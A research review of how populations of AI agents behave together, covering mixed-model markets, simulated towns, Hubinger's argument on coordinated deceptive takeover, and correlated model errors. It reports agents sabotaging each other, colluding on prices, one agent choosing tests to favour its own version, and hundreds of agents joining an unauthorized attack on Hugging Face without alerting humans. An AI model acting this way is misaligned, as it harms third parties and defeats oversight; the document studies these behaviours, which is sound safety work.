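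The strategies of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had opposite effects on the market. In a market of six Qwen3-14B agents, the first bubble took 6.6 periods on average to peak, and the price then took 8.6 periods to fall by half. With one Gemini-3-Flash agent, these times shortened to 6.1 and 5.9 periods, so the bubble was sharper. With one GPT-5 Mini agent, both lengthened to 9.2 periods. Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and was also better at its assigned task. It earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than its Qwen neighbours.

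Testing Gemini-3-Flash only among its own copies could not have shown this. In those runs, every agent forecast 60, so the price stayed at 60 and the model never had to respond to a rising market. Its record was perfectly consistent but covered only one situation. Single-model tests have this problem in general, because copies of a model often expose each other to a narrow range of conditions.

One limitation is that Gemini-3-Flash appears to have encountered the experiment in training. It sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it. Both it and GPT-5 Mini could name the original paper when asked. Neither predicted how high the bubbles would go or simply reproduced the human results, but such a model might still adapt less skilfully in a market that wasn't in its training data.

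Although these markets were mixed, their broad outcome was easy to predict because a bubble formed in every run. The price equation may explain why. To keep the price rising, five trend-followers need to forecast a gap above 60 that is only 1.26 times the current gap, whereas two need to forecast one 3.15 times as large. Saxena and colleagues therefore conclude that some mixed markets vary widely and others don't. They found only one that varies widely, and they leave open where the boundary between the two kinds lies. Models fitted to the members' measured responses might help to locate it.

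### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied mixing in a much richer setting, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents use the tools to move around, talk, write, vote and pay each other. They need energy to survive and must spend credits to restore it. They can punch other agents, steal their credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibit all three. The study ran five towns for 15 days, each with the same ten roles. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth had two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok 4.1 Fast and three on Gemini 3 Flash.

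| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok | 0 of 10, all lost within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, all lost within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 |

The crime counts for the single-model towns come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web post on the study. The post lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper breaks down 237 by agent.

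In the best-known result, Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules three times in 4,122 actions. After a Gemini agent had burned down its home twice, it threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no violations. Emergence AI describes this as agents adopting intimidation and theft when placed with other models, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But three acts of retaliation by one agent in one run are weak evidence that norms spread from one model to another.

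Agents in the Claude town broke its rule against deception. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the town's financial records and confirmed 18 cases, the most of any town. These were mostly agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 deceptions, none by a Claude agent. By this measure, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town, so the direction of the supposed drift depends on which rule one looks at.

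The Grok agents' behavior changed much more than the Gemini agents'. In the town with only Grok agents, where they quickly fell into conflict with each other, 4.6% of their actions broke rules, compared with only 0.4% in the mixed town. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, whereas the higher rate would have produced about 105. The Gemini agents' rate fell only from 5.3% to 4.2%. A forecast based on each model's rate in single-model tests would have been nearly right for Gemini but about ten times too high for Grok.

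All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times, but they don't report how many times or give the other results. They also warn against treating the results as a ranking of models, since they chose inexpensive versions rather than each company's best.

The prompts may also have encouraged some of the trouble. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, while noting that violence was criminal. The arson tool came with an instruction to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which might prompt a model to play such a character. The study also comes from the company that built the platform. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company as an enterprise AI startup, and the company uses the results in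 its post to argue for formally verified safety systems. These are good reasons for an independent team to repeat the experiment, though they don't make the data wrong.

The company published a follow-up in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it ran for 16 days and exposed the agents to staged phishing and misinformation. The researchers said that the agents adapted as they interacted. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This is modest evidence that a single-model town can have a repeatable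 outcome, even with a newer version of the model. The follow-up included only one mixed town, so it can't show how much mixed towns vary.

### Is it the model or the role?

Another weakness of the mixed town is that each role had only one model. The paper counted 237 violations, and two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of them. Flora's role was to control the flow of resources and reward or destabilise others as needed, and Mira's was to run social experiments on the residents. The third Gemini agent committed only three violations. The effects of model and role are therefore hard to separate, and a different assignment of models to roles might have produced a different outcome.

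*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) avoids this problem by rotating models across personas, so that the same persona runs on different models in different simulations. Each persona consists of a name, a short biography and sample posts from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents write posts and comment on each other's in a simulated social network. The study ran 214 simulations, with 20, 30 or 40 agents divided equally between two, three or four models.

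They then asked how much of the difference between agents in comments received per post could be explained by the model and how much by the persona.

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The model therefore mattered more than the persona, increasingly so as the network became more mixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments per agent in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it, while Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, attracted relatively few. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small.

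The steep rise to 31.7% may partly reflect which models were included. Every four-model network contained both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small, the most and least popular models, while many smaller networks lacked one or both. The number of agents also grew with the number of models. The finding that model matters more than persona is therefore better supported than the size of the increase.

The effect worked through the models' writing. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for style and length, knowing the model barely improved predictions of comments. A simple classifier could tell which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, but it could identify which of the 43 personas was used only 33% of the time (chance is about 2%). A persona prompt seems to change what an agent talks about more easily than how it writes. This fits the grid experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues,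 in which different personas had little effect on cooperation.

These findings don't establish what caused the fires in the mixed town, because commenting on a post is different from committing a crime, and a role that tells an agent to destabilise its rivals is a stronger instruction than a biography. Rotating the four models through the ten roles would show directly whether the model or the role was responsible.

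### Why the mixed market varied and the mixed town reportedly did not

Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied between runs of each town, including the mixed one, but the broad outcome stayed the same. Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, found that identical set-ups of their mixed market led to calm in one run and repeated bubbles in the next.

The studies conflict partly because they differ in what they count as the same outcome. The market study uses a fixed numerical rule to decide whether a run contains a bubble. The town researchers assigned labels by judgement, and they labelled the mixed town "high-complexity mixed dynamics", a category for cases that fit none of the others. All 50 runs of the mixed market could probably share such a label. The town researchers also applied their categories loosely. They define collapse as losing more than half the agents before the end,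 but did not label the mixed town a collapse even though it met that definition, with only three survivors. With labels applied this loosely, two runs that ended with three and seven survivors might well have counted as consistent.

A small number of runs can also agree by chance. If Saxena and colleagues had run their mixed market only three times, there would have been about a one in four chance that all three runs agreed on whether a bubble formed. "Several" consistent runs of a town could also be due to chance.

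The difference may also be real. In the market, all six agents respond to one number, so an unusual forecast immediately affects what everyone sees next. In the town, events are spread over many places and thousands of actions, and two agents caused most of the violence. If those two behave similarly in every run, the crime count will be fairly stable whatever the others do. The social network, which was also mixed, partly supports this explanation. Its feed favoured posts that already had many comments, yet the same models came out ahead in run after run. The advantage of gpt-oss-20b appeared in the first quarter of a run and then shrank slightly, so the feedback did not build on itself as it did with prices.

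On this reading, a mixed population is hard to predict when its members' reactions reinforce each other so strongly that an early chance event can determine the result. It can be quite predictable if the outcome is mainly the sum of its members' stable habits. The evidence is still limited to one unpredictable market, one mixed town and one type of social network. Publishing the numbers of survivors and crimes from every run of the mixed town would be an easy way to strengthen this evidence.

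Akkil and colleagues suggest that operators could use the first days of a deployment to predict how it will turn out. Their five towns had clearly diverged within a week. However, the towns had different populations, and telling different populations apart is easier than predicting how a particular one will develop. In the mixed market, 30 of the 50 runs had no bubble in the first 25 periods, but six of those 30 formed one later.

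## Do copies of one model behave predictably together?

Using copies of one model everywhere may avoid some of the unpredictability of mixed populations. In the simulated markets of Saxena and colleagues, nearly every model gave the same broad outcome in each run among its own copies. But testing one copy may not show how the others will behave in use. Copies share all their weights, and therefore every fault, but they receive different instructions, remember different events and occupy different places in a shared environment.

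### The argument that similar systems stand or fall together

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the first very advanced AI systems will probably be much alike. He reasoned that training such a system costs far more than running it, so its owner can afford to run many copies and will fine-tune them for new jobs. Most other organisations will license the system because building a rival is expensive. Those that do build one, such as a government that distrusts foreign technology, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would cost so much. Developers will also use early systems to help build later ones, so the later systems will tend to share the properties of the early ones.

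Hubinger concludes that deployed systems will probably all be aligned (pursuing what their developers intend) or all be misaligned, to about the same degree. A struggle in which people and aligned systems oppose misaligned ones is therefore unlikely. Aligning the first advanced system becomes critical, because its successors will probably share any misalignment and developers may get no chance to correct it.

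He also expects similar systems to coordinate easily, which makes conflict between them less likely but could remove an early warning of deception. A lone deceptive system may act too soon because its developer might replace it or another deceptive system might act first. If all the systems have the same aims, replacing one does less to hinder those aims, so they can wait until they can act together in a way that can't be undone.

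Critics replied that systems alike in one respect can differ in another. Developers who use the same learning algorithm may still produce different models because they fine-tune on different data. A second developer might also copy the parts of a recipe that improve performance and skimp on the parts that improve alignment. Hubinger answered that a sufficiently general system can already do all the tasks, so fine-tuning only selects which one it does and shouldn't change whether it is aligned. However, narrow fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which counts against this answer, at least for current models.

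Hubinger also expects that if separate training runs go wrong, they will do so in similar ways, because the same training process favours the same simple substitutes for the intended goal. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues loosely fits this, since models from separate runs had similar weaknesses, although a weakness to jailbreaks is different from a goal.

A simpler objection to the claim about easy coordination is that people are also built alike and often fail to cooperate. Identical systems can have incompatible goals if those goals refer to themselves or their own users. For example, two copies of a shopping agent would compete if each were told to get the last discounted watch for its own customer. Hubinger accepts that such goals will exist, but thinks conflict between systems that each serve people is much less dangerous than conflict with a misaligned system.

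Hubinger and his main critic disagreed partly because they defined "warning" differently. Hubinger counts only cases in which a deployed system causes obvious harm, while the critic also counts deception that developers discover in the laboratory. The critic pointed out that people deceive each other, and get caught, long before they could seize power. A defender of Hubinger compared advanced systems to a mutinous crew whose members keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, even if their strength grows gradually. Assuming gradual progress and no solution to alignment, the critic put the chance of a major, widely reported incident at 60% and of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%.

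### Do larger models behave more alike?

A later argument gives a statistical reason to expect uniformity. Suppose a developer trains one design many times, with a new seed and a new sample of data each time. For any input $x$, the expected squared error of the trained models splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-\bar{y}(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]+\sigma^2$$

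Here $f(x)$ is one model's prediction, $y$ is the observed answer, $\bar{y}(x)$ is the true average answer, and $\sigma^2$ is noise that no model can predict. The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the models' average prediction is from the true average answer. The variance measures how far individual models scatter around that average prediction, so a low variance means they behave alike.

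Yang and colleagues, and separately Adlam and Pennington, found in 2020 that variance rises, peaks and then falls as networks become very large, whereas traditional theory held that it keeps growing with model size. There is also evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training, which would push different runs towards similar solutions.

Models with a small variance can still differ in important ways. In Adlam and Pennington's results, large networks had a variance of around 0.001. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that two models disagree is twice the variance, which would mean about one disagreement in 500 answers. Average variance is also a poor guide to behavior on unusual inputs, on which the 100 copies of BERT diverged widely despite agreeing on most ordinary examples.

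Literal copies don't have this kind of variance because they come from a single training run. Their behavior differs only because of random sampling and differences in their inputs.

### When copies make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents running on the company's Claude models. In some groups, the agents behaved very similarly. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

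Behavior that is harmless in one agent can cause problems when many agents share it. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Uniformity also weakened competition. Groups of three to eight agents acted as rival sellers with the same costs, and those with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

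Copies of one model can come to behave differently even when they get the same prompt. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum where they could talk. As they worked, the agents came to specialise in different types of flaw.

When copies hold different information, a group can perform much worse than tests of a single copy would suggest. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that should have changed the decision. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. When groups chose wrongly, the agents either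 never mentioned the private facts or mentioned them without changing a consensus that had already formed.

Group size also matters. In the game-building experiment, a smaller share of proposed code changes made it into the shared program as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. The drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most clashes because each largely kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

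### Three copies with incompatible instructions

In the clearest test of coordination between copies, Anthropic gave three copies of one model instructions that could not all be carried out. Each copy ran on its own machine and was told to rewrite the same Python program, located on a fourth machine, in a different language from the one assigned to the other copies. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

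The results fall into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

Agents running on every model tested quickly mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, but the outcomes differed by model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders, removed their own harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

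The truce rate understates the conflict between Mythos 5 agents. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. An operator could therefore confidently predict a truce and still suffer damage before it. Some truces also set aside users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust, a fast programming language, looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers then abandoned what their users had asked for.

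These results weaken Hubinger's claim that similar systems will coordinate easily, since agents with identical weights often fought for hours. They don't refute it for more advanced systems, because Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached an agreement. Anthropic doesn't attribute these agreements simply to greater capability, since its Mythos-class models were also quick to use force. The evidence comes from a company testing its own models on one artificial task, so the exact rates may not hold in other conflicts.

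### Who joined the attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research studied the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

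Timing seems to explain most of the roughly 60 to 40 split between agents that joined the attack and agents that didn't. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined it, so at most about 53 of them stayed out. Since about 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part, some 450 of the abstainers must have been active on the board at other times. Many had stopped running before the attack began or arrived after it had faded.

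Deliberate refusal was rare. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it altogether. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents' situation also determined which of them reached the board. Those that did had usually been given a task they couldn't solve in the intended way, and had started looking for ways to cheat. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that such agents may have been unusually open to influence, because the group's behaviour helped justify what they were already doing. The 90% figure therefore applies to copies in that situation, and a copy with a solvable task might have responded differently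 to the same invitation.

Copies in nearly the same position still took on different roles. The agent that started the board later met another with the same task but a much larger computation budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became a leading organiser. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this organiser sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it. Agents near the end of their budgets came under pressure to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest, and some agreed.

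The group also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto an action, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and went ahead after allowing only about 40 seconds for objections.

Much of this account depends on an analysis by AI agents, which read the records for the investigators. The investigators found several errors in the analysis and expect that others remain. The counts of participants are probably more reliable than the explanations of motive.

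Anderson concludes that misalignment can depend on context and still be highly correlated across copies. If one copy behaves harmfully in a certain situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same. A good record in other situations therefore gives little assurance about how the copies will behave in that one, even if many copies contributed to the record.

The incident partly supports Hubinger, since agents built on the same model acted together on a large scale. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. But Hubinger's prediction concerned systems that hide their aims until they can win. These agents were trying to pass a test, made no attempt to wait, and only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. The attack shows that coordinated misbehaviour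 can come to light early, but it is weak evidence about systems patient enough to hide.

### Twenty-two copies on a ring road

Copies can produce a collective failure even when they have the same instructions and no reason to compete. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) placed 22 simulated cars on a circular road 230 metres long. A copy of the language model GLM-4-Flash drove each car, and every copy had the same prompt to travel steadily at about 30 km/h and never hit the car in front. Every half second, each copy read its speed, the gap ahead and a short history, then chose a change in speed. A separate safety program prevented collisions. The design follows a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which human drivers on a similar track produced waves of stopping and starting without any obstacle.

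The language-model drivers produced such waves too. Their cars averaged 5.44 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. When a conventional car-following program drove all 22 cars, they moved at 7.81 metres per second with almost no variation.

All the cars started evenly spaced at the same speed, but the copies driving them chose nine different speeds at their first decision. Ten seconds into one run, three cars had nearly the same speed and gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres, yet two slowed by 0.1 metres per second and the third sped up by 0.5. According to Qi and Guan, such choices gradually shrink some gaps until a car brakes hard. The car behind then has to brake too, and the disturbance travels backwards around the ring.

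None of the 22 cars kept the same tendency to speed up or slow down across five runs with different seeds. System Neural Diversity would be zero for this population, because every car has the same policy and would choose from the same probabilities if it saw the same thing. Traffic jams can therefore form even when a population is perfectly homogeneous by this measure.

Qi and Guan tried to produce the waves in other ways. Random noise in the conventional cars' acceleration produced a standard deviation in speed of only 0.16 metres per second, and noise that persisted from moment to moment produced 0.37. Permanent differences between the cars' driving settings produced almost no variation in speed. Lowering the language model's temperature from 0.9 to 0.1 barely reduced the waves.

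These controls altered the conventional drivers or the model's temperature, but none removed the language model's randomness entirely while keeping its typical response to traffic. The weak effect of temperature suggests that the shared way of driving matters more than the amount of randomness, perhaps because it amplifies any small disturbance. A fleet that always followed the model's average choice could be used to test this explanation. The results also come from one small model, with only three runs for the main condition.

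Qi and Guan then replaced some of the language-model drivers with the conventional program.

| Language-model drivers out of 22 | Runs with free flow | Runs with a jam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

A jam was predictable in every run with six language-model drivers, but with five it was as uncertain as the bubbles in the mixed market. The threshold also depends on how crowded the road is. When the ring held only 10 cars, no share of language-model drivers set off the waves.

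## Does mixing different models cancel their errors?

Mixing models can reduce errors if the models judge the same thing separately and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose five models each estimate a used car's sale price. If two estimates are too high and three are too low, the average will probably be closer to the price than most of the estimates. But if all five models miss the same rust, their estimates will tend to be too high, and so will the average. The benefit therefore depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate, and the errors of current language models correlate quite strongly.

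### What an average can remove

Let $e_i$ be the error of member $i$. Suppose each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\Big)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big]$$

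Adding members shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. With five members, it drops to $0.20\sigma^2$ if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to $0.68\sigma^2$ if $\rho=0.6$. Increasing the group from five to a hundred at $\rho=0.6$ would lower it only to about $0.60\sigma^2$. A group of $n$ members has the same variance as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent members, which is about 1.5 for five members at $\rho=0.6$.

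The formula assumes that all members are equally good. If one model's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4, the error of their plain average has a variance of 1.25 even when their errors are uncorrelated, so the better model does better alone. The formula also ignores any bias that the members share. If all five models overprice cars by 500 euros on average, their mean is also 500 euros too high on average.

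Majority votes work in a similar way. If five independent members each err 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Now suppose that each member still errs 20% of the time overall, but errs on 5% of the easier questions, which make up three quarters of the total, and on 65% of the rest. The members don't copy each other or communicate. The majority is nevertheless wrong 19% of the time, so the vote is almost useless. On the hard questions it is wrong 76% of the time, which is worse than a single member.

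### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Long before language models existed, software engineers hoped that voting would make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, a system of three fairly reliable programs could be extremely reliable.

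*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

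Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Sharing a university didn't explain this, because one program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

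Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of the common failures, but Knight and Leveson had ruled out that cause for the faults they examined.

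The experiment's published counts suggest that voting would have reduced failures, although it is often remembered as a defeat for N-version programming. If an engineer had picked three of the 27 programs at random and let them vote, at least two would have failed together on about 37 inputs per million. That is far more than the one per million expected if failures were independent, but far fewer than the 702 on which the average program failed. One very faulty program inflates that average; the median program failed on 97. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton that reached a similar conclusion, that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated.

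Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They said that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, and advised against relying on such systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available, but they didn't reject the method. Some of its supporters attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

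Testing can't show whether programs fail independently in the most critical systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli make this point about ultra-reliable software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they consider the arguments for simply assuming independence too weak.

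### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two programs written separately then both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

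The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, which is almost always the case. So, as with the five voters above, the programmers can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, so that each method has its own hard inputs. The probability that a program of each kind fails is then

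$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big)$$

and the covariance can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 20% of invoices in foreign currencies and never on domestic ones, method B does the reverse, and the two kinds of invoice are equally common. Each method fails 10% of the time. Two A programs fail together on 2% of invoices, which is twice what independence predicts, while an A and a B program never do. The lesson for AI is that a second model from another company may add little if it finds the same questions hard. A database lookup or a human check may add more, even if it is less accurate overall, because it has different weaknesses.

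Another, more cautious way to use two different programs is to stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, leaving backup procedures to take over. This requires a safe fallback, but it doesn't require the majority to be right. It fails only if both programs make matching mistakes.

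Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes renewed interest in N-version programming to language models, which have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Whether those versions fail independently depends on how similar the models' errors are.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

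More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture adds 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds about 5. Buying from different vendors therefore seems to help somewhat, but less than one might hope.

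The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong together, so it isn't the $\rho$ in the variance formula. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. It builds on an older score called error consistency,

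$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

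Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings, but the two studies are not independent because both took answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice exams are quite unlike most of what agents do now.

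Models are also less reliable at judging models similar to them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the accuracy of the model being judged. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct.

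Two forecasting studies give correlations that fit the variance formula more directly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors of agents running on the same model correlated at about 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. This gap is within the market's margin of error of 5.2 points, so the result shows no benefit from adding copies but doesn't show that adding them did harm.

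*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so averaging all three would leave 83% to 88% of a single model's error variance, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and similar architectures as causes. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

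However, these correlations overstate the faults that the three models share. Two perfect forecasters who both put the chance of rain at 70% will both be off by 30 points if it rains and by 70 points if it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, though neither has made a mistake. For the same reason, the figures don't show that three vendors' models are more alike than copies of one model. The other study counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Chang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using jailbreaks and found that separate pretraining reduced the overlap in weaknesses but left most of it.

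### When is agreement excessive?

Researchers call a population a monoculture if it relies on one model, or on models so similar that they share faults. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether a population counts as a monoculture depends on what one treats as independent behaviour, and on which models and questions one includes. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy alone predicts, even if neither influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect.

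How similar models' answers look depends on what they are compared with, as a dispute about creative writing shows. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that example with several methods, none of which supported the two clusters. It also objects that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of answers look uniform. Some of the effect survives the reanalysis, and the paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real. It also shows that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, a remedy the original study had considered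 inadequate.

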